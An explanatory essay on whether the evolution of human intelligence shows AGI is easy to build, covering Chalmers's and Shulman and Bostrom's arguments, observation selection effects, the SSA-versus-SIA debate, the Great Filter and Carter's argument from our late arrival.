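# Does the Evolution of Human Intelligence Show That AGI Is Easy to Build?

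## What is the evolutionary argument about AI?

Proponents of the evolutionary argument about artificial intelligence (AI) reason that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers can probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Evolution varied organisms blindly and kept whatever reproduced best, whereas engineers can plan, reason from theory and copy what already works. Proponents therefore also conclude that engineers will not need anything like the billions of years that evolution took.

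Philosophers and AI researchers have used this inference since at least the 1970s. The main objection is that human intelligence may have evolved by luck. Any beings able to ask how easily intelligence evolves must live where it did evolve, so their own existence may be poor evidence that evolution usually produces intelligence.

### Moravec's comparison with flight

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued that birds, bats and insects had shown heavier-than-air flight to be possible before any engineer achieved it, and that animals show the same about intelligence. He thought the existence of intelligent animals should give people "great confidence" of matching them "in short order". He added that engineers far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of building working aeroplanes.

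Moravec also used the comparison to explain why AI research was going slowly. Flight is very hard with an engine too weak for its weight and much easier with a powerful one, and he thought AI researchers lacked powerful enough computers. He estimated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and he expected that electronics could close the gap in a decade. Moravec (1998) later calculated that the capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during evolution.

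John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote a sceptical response within weeks of the 1976 essay, titled *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy 1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach that level if they were programmed well enough. On McCarthy's view, the field mainly lacked ideas, and it is harder to predict when those will arrive than when hardware will be fast enough.

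Birds likewise proved that flight was possible, but people watched them for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The argument supports a forecast only if there is also some reason to think that engineers could fairly easily achieve what evolution did.

### Chalmers's two premises

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state that reason explicitly. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument in two premises, which in slightly different words are:

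1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then people can produce AI of at least that level before long.

It follows that such AI will exist before long unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop it. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he thought that human-level AI within three decades would be surprising, but that it was more likely than not to arrive before 2100. The argument for premise 2 is that evolution worked without prior intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the same thing much faster.

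Chalmers noted that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, depended on a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To separate these objections from the rest, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. With this wording, someone who attributes human intelligence to extraordinary luck must deny premise 1, and premise 2 becomes easier to accept.

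This amendment makes the argument clearer but not stronger. Premise 1 was originally a fact of biology. It now also includes the claim that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky, which we cannot infer from the fact that humans exist.

### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim about luck a separate premise. They also noticed that people who appeal to evolution may have one of two different arguments in mind. One treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is manageable by whatever method engineers choose, and the other proposes to repeat evolution's method on a computer.

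They call the former the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then this was "non-hard" for evolution to do.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
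5. Therefore engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument treats evolution as a search through possible algorithms, some of which would produce human-level intelligence on affordable hardware. If blind search (variation and selection without foresight) can find one of these without special luck, then they cannot be very rare or well hidden, and people who understand what they are looking for should find one too.

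Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's achievement as an upper bound on how hard the problem is. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the problem should be much easier than that for us. He gives supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that come more easily to a modern civilisation than to evolution. But engineers have far less time and far fewer trials than evolution had, and Shulman allows that the advantage of foresight may differ from problem to problem.

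So premise 3 needs evidence from a source other than evolution that engineers are good at this particular kind of problem. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out, someone confident enough in the ingenuity of AI researchers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search, and so would not need the evolutionary argument. The argument therefore matters only to people with moderate confidence in engineers.

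The argument from evolutionary algorithms asks less of the engineers' ingenuity. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, discards the worst and repeats. The argument keeps premises 1 and 2 and then continues:

3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as natural selection carried out in producing intelligence.
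4. Therefore people will before long be able to produce human-level intelligence by running genetic algorithms.

The argument depends on how much computation it would take to reproduce the evolution of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom found that it would take far more than foreseeable hardware could provide, unless engineers could make the search very much more efficient than natural evolution.

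Both arguments fail without premise 2. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of the planets that have life. Then the search that found it was much larger than the history of the Earth, because it includes all the planets where evolution ran for billions of years without producing intelligence. Reliably repeating the process would require simulating those planets too. The argument from problem difficulty relies on the fact that even a blind process produced intelligence, but this would show only that an unlikely outcome tends to happen somewhere given enough tries.

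### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom describe two hypotheses to show why premise 2 matters. Under Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence that evolution can easily find, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

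That number is deliberately extreme. For comparison, the observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms. There are intermediate possibilities between the two hypotheses, and these would weaken the argument much less. If intelligence evolved on one living planet in a thousand, for example, someone rerunning evolution should expect to need about a thousand runs.

But we should expect to observe the same thing under both hypotheses. The Alignment Forum's *observation selection effect* introduces the idea with a telephone poll, which reaches only people who have phones. If the pollster asks them whether they have a phone, all of them will say yes, whether 99 per cent of the population has one or only 1 per cent, so their answers don't show how common phones are. Similarly, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, however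 rarely that happens. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the evidence can be seen only where observers exist.

In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey that asks all the intelligent beings in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on their planet. All of them say yes, but if we don't know how many planets there are or how many beings replied, we learn nothing about how easily intelligence evolves. Bostrom adds that this reasoning holds only if the universe is big enough for intelligence to have evolved somewhere, whether it evolves easily or not. If Hard Intelligence implied that there would probably be no observers anywhere, our existence would count against it. With odds of 1 in 10^1000, the universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see, though some cosmological theories do describe a universe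 that is infinite or large enough.

The comparison with flight fails here. People would presumably exist even if birds and bats had never evolved flight, so flying animals are evidence that flight is not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman makes the same point about sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, but we would find intelligence here however hard it was to evolve.

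### Bayesian updating

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this difference. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines it, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Shulman and Bostrom give an example with echolocation, the natural sonar of bats and dolphins. Suppose we start with even odds between two hypotheses, that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers like us and that it evolves on only 1 per cent of them. Finding it on Earth was certain under the first hypothesis and had a 1 in 100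 chance under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 100 and the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the first. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against the first hypothesis would end at 10 to 1 against it.

Under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, every civilisation may be certain to find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. If so, the likelihood ratio for our finding this is 1, and the odds between the two hypotheses don't change.

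Not everyone agrees that the ratio is 1. Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Roger White, think the evidence is that intelligence evolved on *this* planet, Earth, and not merely on whichever planet the observers live on. Any particular planet is far more likely to produce intelligence if Non-hard Intelligence is true, so the evidence described this way strongly favours it. Bostrom rejects that description. The two leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, also give different answers.

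Chalmers took the objection seriously in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He still thought the evolutionary argument worth attention, but decided it was probably best to give it "a secondary role". He now rested his case for human-level AI mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain.

### A short timeline of life on Earth

We may learn more from the details of when and how we evolved than from the mere fact that we did, but some of the dates are much firmer than others. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* estimates that this ancestor lived between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years ago, using genes that had already duplicated before then. For photosynthesis that releases oxygen, Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, follows the bulk of the geological evidence but notes that some genetic and chemical studies point to an earlier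 origin. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, rely on the least controversial fossils, so each group may be older than its date suggests.

| Event | Approximate date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth forms | 4.54 billion years ago | Shulman and Bostrom |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 billion years ago | *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* |
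| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 3.2–2.8 billion years ago | Westall |
| Oldest fossils of eukaryotes, the group with complex cells that includes animals and plants | 1.67–1.63 billion years ago | Mills and colleagues |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal | at least 560 million years ago | Shulman and Bostrom |
| Start of the Phanerozoic, the present eon, rich in animal fossils | 539 million years ago | Mills and colleagues |
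| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 6 million years ago | Shulman and Bostrom |
| Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | Fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco |
| The Earth becomes uninhabitable | 0.5–1.5 billion years from now | Mills and colleagues |

McCarthy remarked in 1976 that evolution had apparently spent most of its time at the lower levels, and modern dates support this. About two and a half billion years separate the last common ancestor of all living things from the oldest fossils of complex cells. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, and the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about one seven-hundredth of the time since that common ancestor.

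## Does our own existence show that intelligence evolves easily?

Our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily under one of the two leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence, but under the other it may be no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The relative odds of Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ between the two theories by a factor of about 10^1000.

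### God's Coin Toss

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) argues for the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the principle that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers in your reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under SSA, a hypothesis gains support if a large proportion of those observers would be in your situation.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist, in proportion to the absolute number of such observers. People who accept SIA normally combine it with SSA, and Shulman and Bostrom call the combination "SIA" for short.

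The theories give different answers to a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You know all this, and you then discover you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

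| Stage | Odds of heads to tails under SSA | Odds of heads to tails under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| You take into account that you exist | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| You learn that your room is one of the first ten | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Under SSA, your existence doesn't change the odds, because everyone in the reference class is in your situation however the coin landed. Your room number does change the odds, because everyone is in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 10 people in 1,000 are if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the probability of heads is 100/101, about 99 per cent.

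Under SIA, the fact that you exist makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails produces a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then multiplies the odds of heads by 100, as before, so the two adjustments cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2. You can reach the same answer more quickly by noticing that exactly ten people are in the first ten rooms whichever way the coin lands, so you have no reason to favour either result.

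The physicist Ken Olum thinks the dispute depends on whether you might not have existed. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. In one version, she tosses the coin and picks ten volunteers at random for heads or a thousand for tails. If she picks you, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, which agrees with SIA. In the other version, she promises to include you whatever the result, so your presence is no evidence about the coin, which agrees with SSA. Olum argues that God's Coin Toss resembles the random version, because everyone in the rooms is in the same position. In the promise version, she can guarantee places to at most ten people, because there are only ten places if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, most of the thousand have no guarantee and would have to reason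 differently from you.

The weak point of this argument is that, unlike volunteers, who exist before the experimenter picks them, people do not exist in a pool before God creates them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers SIA, but he admits in *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021) that he has no good account of what the "hat" of possible people is or how anyone gets drawn from it.

### Hard Intelligence under SSA

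If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so under SSA our existence does not change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence.

This holds only if the universe is large enough for someone to evolve either way, and it is worth working out how large that is. Suppose there are N planets with life, and that each has an independent chance p of producing intelligence. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so:

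chance that intelligence evolves somewhere = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Np is the expected number of planets with intelligence. If it is much greater than 1, intelligence is almost certain to evolve somewhere, and making p larger hardly raises the chance. If Np is far below 1, the chance is approximately Np itself. With a million living planets and a p of one in a billion, it is about 1 in 1,000. Our existence would then favour a p that makes intelligence almost certain over this one by a factor of about 1,000. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive the same formula and conclude that a person's existence rules out little except values of p below roughly 1/N.

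Hard Intelligence is far below that limit in any universe of ordinary size. If there were only 10^22 living planets, Np would be 10^−978, and the fact that anyone exists would refute Hard Intelligence. But nobody knows how large the universe is. Suppose we give a 1 per cent probability to a universe so vast that intelligence evolves somewhere even under Hard Intelligence, and assume that the size of the universe is independent of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Then observers have at least a 1 per cent chance of existing under Hard Intelligence, so our existence can lower its odds by a factor of at most 100. Under SSA, the strength of this evidence against Hard Intelligence is therefore limited by how confident we are that the universe is not enormous.

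To learn more under SSA, we have to look for facts that observers would not find on every planet with intelligence, such as when the main steps in evolution happened and which abilities evolved more than once.

### Hard Intelligence under SIA

SIA makes such facts almost irrelevant. For a universe of any given size, Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so under SIA our existence multiplies its odds by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against one cent that it is false. Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument" that intelligence evolves easily. It would also outweigh most estimates based on fossil dates.

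However, SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers have the same evidence as us, not just more observers of any kind. Our evidence includes the facts that humans evolved about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and that we see no sign of aliens.

Our late arrival counts against the hypothesis that intelligence evolves very easily. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, more planets would have civilisations, but fewer would have one that arose as late as ours. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest that the self-indication assumption (SIA) may favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and does so on many, but not all, planets with life.

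The absence of any sign of alien civilisations is a more complicated constraint. If civilisations were common and tended to spread through space, one would probably have reached the Earth before humans evolved, or would at least be visible. Something must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads, and the economist Robin Hanson named this obstacle, or series of obstacles, the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, for instance if life or intelligence hardly ever evolves, or ahead of us, if interstellar travel is practically impossible or civilisations almost always destroy themselves before they spread.

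In *SIA doomsday* (2010), Katja Grace argues that under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the filter is probably ahead of us. Suppose there are a trillion suitable planets. With an early filter, one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and all thousand of those civilisations spread. With a late filter, every planet reaches our stage, but only one civilisation in a billion spreads. Both cases end with a thousand spreading civilisations, so the sky is about equally likely to look empty. But the late filter produces a billion times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA raises its odds by that factor. Hanson accepted the result in *Very Bad News*, writing that "given a great filter, self-indication implies doom".

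A late filter would be bad for humanity, but it helps the evolutionary argument because intelligence could still evolve often. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if such a filter had an initial probability of only 0.1 per cent, SIA would make it far more probable than the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely rare. The argument also doesn't require civilisations to be doomed, since the sky would look just as empty if they survived but stayed at home or hid.

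Critics of Grace's argument have had mixed success. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised an objection that its author later withdrew. *SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. Time matters because a civilisation that arose before most others would see an empty sky even if nothing stopped civilisations from spreading.

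*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) models a universe in which civilisations spread by sending self-replicating probes from galaxy to galaxy, leaving no room for new observers. Let λ be the rate at which such waves of probes start in each galaxy, and assume that civilisations like ours arise at a rate proportional to λ. The expected number of observers like us is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k depends on how fast the probes travel and how long they have had. Raising λ produces more civilisations, but their probes also fill more of the universe before others can evolve. SIA therefore gives the most weight to λ = 1/k, where the expected number of observers like us is greatest and the probes have filled about 63 per cent of the universe.

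Probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 10^17, had ever launched them. So if every civilisation sent out probes, SIA would favour a universe in which intelligence was very rare by the standards relevant to rerunning evolution. But SIA counts against the assumption that they all do, because universes where fewer civilisations send probes have room for many more observers like us. Even so, the model shows why SIA refutes a figure like 1 in 10^1000 much more securely than it establishes that intelligence evolves on most living planets.

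Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument complicates matters further. If simulated brains can be conscious and advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, then simulated people with our experiences could vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Even if this seems unlikely at first, SIA can make it nearly certain. Shulman and Bostrom infer that SIA would then favour the view that intelligence evolves often enough for advanced civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing. If intelligence evolved even more easily, the number of observers like us would hardly increase.

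Counting simulated observers also weakens the prediction of doom, because the hypotheses with the most observers are then ones on which some civilisations survive and become very powerful. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues this in detail, and *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* found that SIA no longer implied doom once the model included simulations of people like us.

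These arguments also bear on whether AGI is feasible, and they support opposite conclusions. Shulman and Bostrom report Grace's suggestion that powerful AI should make interstellar travel easier. If so, a late filter that keeps the sky empty is some evidence that such AI is not feasible. They think the simulation argument probably outweighs this evidence. Advanced AI would make it easier to create huge simulated populations, so SIA favours hypotheses on which AI is possible.

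### The presumptuous philosopher

Many people find it absurd that anyone could learn so much about the cosmos by reflecting on their own existence. Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA illustrates this with a thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the options to two cosmological theories, one of which implies a universe with a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely to be true.

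Olum defends the philosopher. He argues that if an accepted theory implied that both small and large universes existed, we would all agree that we were almost certainly in a large one, and that we should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones. He also offers a way to soften the result. If a stranger offers you 10 dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse. You will still refuse if he raises the offer to 10 million, so your confidence that he will pay must fall at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Perhaps the starting probability of a theory should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the advantage of having more observers.

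But this softer answer would not save Hard Intelligence from SIA, because Hard and Non-hard Intelligence can both be true of a universe of the same size and differ only in how densely intelligence occurs within it. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal argues that the philosopher is right when the theories differ about the density of observers, but that we can draw no clear conclusion when they differ about the size of the universe.

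Neal tests such cases by imagining companions for the observers. Suppose that every living planet has a watcher who would exist whether or not intelligence evolved there. If the Earth's watcher sees humans evolve, she should become more confident that intelligence evolves easily, because under Hard Intelligence she would almost certainly not have seen intelligence evolve. If we and the watcher then told each other everything we know, it would be odd if we still disagreed. Someone who accepts SSA can reply that the disagreement is to be expected, since watchers can meet humans only on planets where humans evolved. But the watcher knows that too, and it gives her no reason to change her mind.

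Carlsmith defends SIA by comparing the presumptuous philosopher with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, erase her memory of that awakening and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? SIA gives 1/3, because tails produces two awakenings for every one with heads, while SSA as usually applied gives 1/2. Carlsmith finds the arguments for 1/3 compelling, and Neal considers them conclusive. But if tails led to a trillion awakenings instead of two, the same reasoning would make Beauty almost certain of tails. Carlsmith sees this as the presumptuous philosopher's inference in a different setting, so he thinks a theory that avoids that inference will probably have to give up 1/3 too.

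A more serious difficulty is that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in such a world. Carlsmith doesn't like this but points out that infinities cause similar trouble for other theories that people still use, such as expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty.

That reply may save SIA as a general theory, but the problem still directly affects what SIA implies about evolution. In an infinite universe, Hard and Non-hard Intelligence both imply infinitely many observers like us, so neither gives a larger number. To recover the factor of 10^1000, we need an additional rule, such as comparing the number of observers in equal volumes of space. Followers of SSA also need such a rule to calculate proportions in an infinite world, but they do not rely on it for a factor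 of 10^1000.

### Reference classes and the doomsday argument

The main problem for SSA is choosing the reference class. Olum changes God's Coin Toss so that tails produces ten humans in the first ten rooms and 990 chimpanzees in the rest. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. Heads is about 99 per cent likely if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, and 50 per cent if they don't. Under SSA, you have to decide whether chimpanzees count as observers before you can say how likely heads is, even though you know you aren't one.

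The choice of reference class matters just as much for the evolution of intelligence. Neal writes the SSA likelihood as the number of observers with your evidence divided by the number in the reference class. If the class contains only evolved intelligent beings, both numbers are about 10^1000 times larger under Non-hard Intelligence, and the difference cancels. If the class contains every animal on every living planet, the total is roughly the same under both hypotheses, since most of the animals would be there anyway, but intelligent beings are up to 10^1000 times more common under Non-hard Intelligence. Finding that you are one of them would then support Non-hard Intelligence about as strongly as it does under SIA. So SSA leaves the odds unchanged only if we exclude animals that are not intelligent from the reference class.

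There is some reason to exclude animals that cannot ask how intelligence evolved from the reference class, since they cannot be reasoning about it as we are. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a starting probability in Bayesian reasoning, where people can reasonably differ. Neal answers that a reference class, unlike a starting probability, does not express a belief about the world, so it should not affect what we believe about the facts.

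Brewer and colleagues think the problem is only apparent. For example, someone born in Wales can treat herself as a random draw from the population of the United Kingdom or of the whole world. Either way, her birth is evidence about the proportion of British people who are Welsh, and the wider class only adds evidence about the British share of the world's population. They conclude that any class will do if it is large enough for the question. But if we ask what proportion of living things are intelligent, their rule seems to require a class that includes all living things, and our existence then favours a high proportion. Their own finding that our existence provides little evidence about the abundance of life depends on using conscious observers as the class.

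The other well-known objection is that SSA leads to the doomsday argument. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* introduces the argument with the example of Allied statisticians in the Second World War, who used serial numbers to estimate how many tanks Germany had built. If you see one tank, numbered N, a sensible estimate of the total is about 2N − 1, because your tank was probably near the middle of the series. The doomsday argument treats your place in the order of human births as a serial number.

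In Olum's example, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and the total will eventually be either 200 billion, if humanity dies out fairly soon, or 200 trillion. Under SSA with humans as the reference class, you are a thousand times more likely to have your particular birth rank if the total is 200 billion. Someone who initially gave early extinction a 1 per cent probability should therefore raise it to about 91 per cent.

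SSA also leads to stranger conclusions. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, and humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if it does, which would greatly increase the number of future people. Under SSA, the explosion is then improbable, because that future would make us unusually early humans. This holds even if the star has already exploded and its light has yet to reach us. Bostrom has argued that such results are less paradoxical than they look, but Olum thinks it simpler to reject the reasoning that produces them.

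SIA removes the original doomsday argument. Under SIA, your existence makes a future with a thousand times as many people a thousand times more probable, which exactly cancels the effect of your early birth rank. Some supporters of SSA, including the philosopher John Leslie, accept the argument's conclusion. Brewer and colleagues regard its effect as modest and compare the odd cases to misleading samples in statistics. Someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about the world might well conclude that Monaco was bigger than the United States, but few people are born there.

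SIA may do little to avoid predictions of doom. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared three principles, including SSA and SIA, and found that all of them can raise the estimated risk of human extinction if there is a Great Filter. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, presents a version of the doomsday argument that puts the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2 per cent a year over the coming century under both SSA and SIA.

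### Alternatives to SSA and SIA

Neal rejects both assumptions and proposes full non-indexical conditioning. Under this method, you take into account everything you know, including all your memories, but treat it only as evidence that *someone* with those memories exists, not that this person is you. You therefore don't have to choose a reference class, which would mean deciding what kind of observer you are.

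In God's Coin Toss, the method agrees with SIA. Each person created has the same tiny chance of having exactly your memories, including the memory of a particular room number. The first ten rooms are full whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the two outcomes remain equally likely. The method also gives nearly the same result as SIA for the evolution of intelligence. If ε is the chance that a planet with intelligence produces someone with your exact memories, the probability that such a person exists somewhere is about Npε, which is proportional to p.

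Brewer and colleagues show how strong this evidence is. They start with a log-uniform prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet, meaning that every order of magnitude within chosen bounds is equally likely at the outset. Neal's method then gives a 99.9 per cent probability that this chance is above 1 in 1,000, using only the evidence that the person reasoning exists. The same calculation applies to the chance that life leads to conscious observers. Brewer and colleagues consider this inference no better than the presumptuous philosopher's.

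But Neal's method gives this result only in a universe small enough that your memories are unlikely to occur twice, and he restricts most of his discussion to such universes. In an infinite universe with enough variety, someone with exactly your memories almost certainly exists even under Hard Intelligence, so the likelihood ratio goes back to 1.

Brewer and colleagues' own method, full indexical conditioning, adds a step that treats you as a random draw from all the observers who exist. This cancels the advantage of hypotheses with more observers, leaving only the probability that anyone exists, 1 − (1 − p)^N. It therefore agrees with SSA about God's Coin Toss and, when the reference class is conscious observers, about Hard Intelligence.

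Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory replaces the question of what to believe with that of what to do. *Anthropics without reference classes* describes the idea as thinking of yourself as "the collection of all your copies at once". You keep the ordinary probabilities and choose the action that would have the best results if everyone in your position chose it too.

Suppose that everyone in God's Coin Toss, before learning their room number, can buy a ticket that pays one pound if the coin landed tails. Two buyers can agree that the coin was fair and still pay different prices, depending on whether they care about total or average winnings. A buyer who cares about the total should pay up to 99p, as someone who accepts SIA would, because a thousand people gain if the coin landed tails and only ten lose if it landed heads. A buyer who cares about the average should pay no more than 50p,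 as someone who accepts SSA would.

Similarly, someone who wants the best total outcome across all civilisations should act as though intelligence evolves easily, because if it does, vastly more civilisations are making the same choice. Someone who cares about the average outcome has no such reason. Neither can infer from their own existence how easily intelligence evolves, so the theory doesn't support premise 2 of the evolutionary argument as a claim about the world. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing a policy than for forecasting AGI.

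A forecaster who cannot decide between SSA and SIA could average their results. Suppose she gives each theory a 50 per cent probability and starts with even odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. SIA raises the probability of Non-hard Intelligence to almost exactly 100 per cent, and SSA in a vast universe leaves it at 50 per cent, so the average is 75 per cent. If she had started with Non-hard Intelligence at 10 per cent, the average would be 55 per cent. Most of either average comes from her confidence in SIA, which fossils and animal experiments are unlikely to change. Evidence from the history of life can still change the part that depends on SSA.

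## What does the lateness of our arrival suggest?

Our late arrival suggests that intelligence does not evolve very easily, and that its evolution required a few improbable steps rather than hundreds. But our lateness provides almost no evidence of how improbable those steps were.

The argument starts from the coincidence that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) pointed out that life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and that the Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years in all. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak. These causes are unrelated, so one period could easily have been thousands or millions of times longer than the other.

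### Carter's three possibilities

Carter compares the habitable window, the period during which a planet can support the life in question, with the time evolution would typically need to produce observers if it had unlimited time. This typical time may be very different from the time evolution took on Earth, because Earth may have been lucky. The typical time could be much shorter than the window, about the same length, or much longer.

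If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, most civilisations would arise early in their planet's history, and Carter could think of no particular reason why ours should have been so delayed. If the two times were about the same, our date would be unsurprising, but a time set by biology would happen to match one set by astrophysics. Carter thought this coincidence worth taking seriously only if there was convincing evidence that the typical time was neither much shorter nor much longer.

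The remaining possibility is that observers typically take much longer to evolve than their planet stays habitable. In that case, most habitable planets never produce observers. On the few that do, evolution must have gone unusually fast, because observers can't evolve after the habitable period ends. But evolving very early in that period would take even more luck than evolving late, so most observers should find, as we do, that a large part of it had passed before they arrived. Carter concluded that this was probably our situation and that civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

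When Carter presented the argument, W. H. McCrea objected that it almost seemed to require evolution to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that the end of the window had no effect on our past. Its only effect is on the sample, which excludes planets where intelligence evolves too slowly. If stars could burn for ever, civilisations would eventually become far more common, but nearly all would arise much later than ours did.

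To test Carter's reasoning with numbers, suppose that producing observers takes a single random event, equally likely to happen in any year, and that the window lasts 5.5 billion years. Among planets where observers arrive in time, arrival at 4.4 billion years is about 15 times less probable if the event typically takes one billion years than if it typically takes extremely long. The factor is about 600 if the event typically takes 500 million years, and more than 10^17 if it takes 100 million. So the case against a very short typical time is strong, unless something such as a shortage of oxygen held evolution up until recently.

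The same calculation is only weak evidence against a typical time close to the length of the window. If the typical time were 4.4 billion years, our date would be about two-thirds as probable as it is with an extremely long one. The case against such a time therefore depends almost entirely on its prior probability. Someone with a log-uniform prior from a million years to 10^30 years gives only about 4 per cent to times within a factor of three or so of the window, but someone with reason to narrow the range to between 100 million and 100 billion years would give those times a third. Carter preferred to leave the range wide because biologists could not begin to calculate the typical time from first principles.

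Carter's argument also needs something like SSA. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) writes that we should treat ourselves as a random sample from comparable observers throughout the history of the universe. SIA instead favours the coincidence that Carter set aside, because with a single random event, the expected number of observers who arrive exactly when we did is greatest if the event's typical time is 4.4 billion years.

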